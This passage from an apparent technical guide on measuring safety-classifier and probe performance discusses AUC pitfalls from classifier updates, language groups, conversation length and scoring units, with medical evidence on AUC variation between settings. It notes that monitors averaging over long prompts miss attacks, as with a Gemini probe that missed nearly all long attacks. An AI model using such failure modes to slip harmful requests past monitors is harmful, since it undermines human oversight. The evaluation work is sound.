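A team could easily make the mistake in the last two rows if its composite set combines red-team scores stored months ago with benign scores from current traffic. The team can fix the comparison by rescoring everything with one classifier version, but not by weighting. If the original text is gone, it can instead count only the pairs in which the same version scored both conversations. The pooled figure of 0.92 measures only how well the scores rank conversations across an update when nobody adjusts for it.

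Differences between languages can cause the same problem without any update. If the 1.3-point shift applies to one language that makes up 10% of each class, the overall AUC is still 0.94. Yet a threshold that flags 1% of benign conversations in the main language would flag about 15% in the other. The weighted AUC is correct here but reflects little of this increase, so a team should also report false positive rates for each large language group. Sandoval and Topcu tested their alarm only on English data, so it is unclear how well it would detect a problem confined to another language.

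When a conversation's score is the highest score of any of its parts, longer conversations have more chances for a false alarm. If each part has an independent 0.1% chance, a conversation with 10 parts has a 1% chance of a false flag and one with 500 parts has a 39% chance. Alfano and colleagues found that detection got worse for every method as the amount of preceding text grew, though only 29 conversations reached 128,000 tokens, and content varied along with length. Averaging scores over a long prompt can instead cause false negatives, as with the Gemini probe that missed nearly all long attacks.

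The choice of unit can even change which classifier scores higher. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one with a label for each chunk and the other with a single label for each conversation. They measured a partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that chance is 0.5. In one pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.90 on harmful requests and the conversation-trained probe scored 0.64. On whole conversations, the conversation-trained probe was slightly ahead, at 0.958 to 0.947. Stratifying by length, setting a threshold for each length and choosing a unit that matches the intended use avoid most of this confusion.

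### How much AUCs vary between medical settings

Medicine has the best record of how a model's AUC changes in new settings. In *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,603 tests, on new groups of patients, of 469 models that predict outcomes in cardiovascular disease. After allowing for sampling error, the AUC of a typical model varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.055. Even if the average AUC were known exactly, a 95% interval for the AUC in the next setting would extend about 0.1 in each direction.

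The CRUSADE model had an AUC of 0.82 (interval 0.77 to 0.87) in its first outside test. After nine tests, its average AUC was 0.69, and the interval for its AUC in a new setting was 0.50 to 0.89. More tests give a more precise estimate of the average but don't remove the variation between settings. EuroSCORE, a model for heart surgery patients, was tested 83 times, and its AUC in the next hospital was still uncertain.

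Weighting could remove only part of this variation. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite an earlier set of 158 tests in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in clinical-trial patients. A narrower mix of patients explained about half of the fall, which weights could in principle correct. The researchers attribute the rest to model misspecification, including changed relationships between the predictors and the outcome. Reweighting the original patients would not reveal these problems.

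In the three-stratum example, the weighted AUC was 0.875 with a standard error of 0.044, which gives an interval of 0.79 to 0.96 for the month the team sampled. An interval for another product, or for the same product a year later, must also include the variation between settings. Using the medical figure of 0.055 for that variation, the standard deviation becomes √(0.044² + 0.055²), or 0.070, and the interval widens to run from 0.74 to the maximum of 1.

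Nobody has shown that AUC varies as much for safety classifiers as for cardiovascular models, whose average AUC was only about 0.73. An AUC near 1 has less room to vary. If the variation is instead constant on the log-odds scale, the medical figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 at an AUC of 0.875, and the interval would be 0.77 to 0.98. A company could measure the variation directly by repeating the weighted evaluation in different months and products. With only a few repetitions, however, standard methods often estimate the variation as zero, and the interval for the next setting is then far too narrow. In the medical data, assuming a standard deviation of 0.055 gave intervals with close to the intended coverage, even with only one earlier test.
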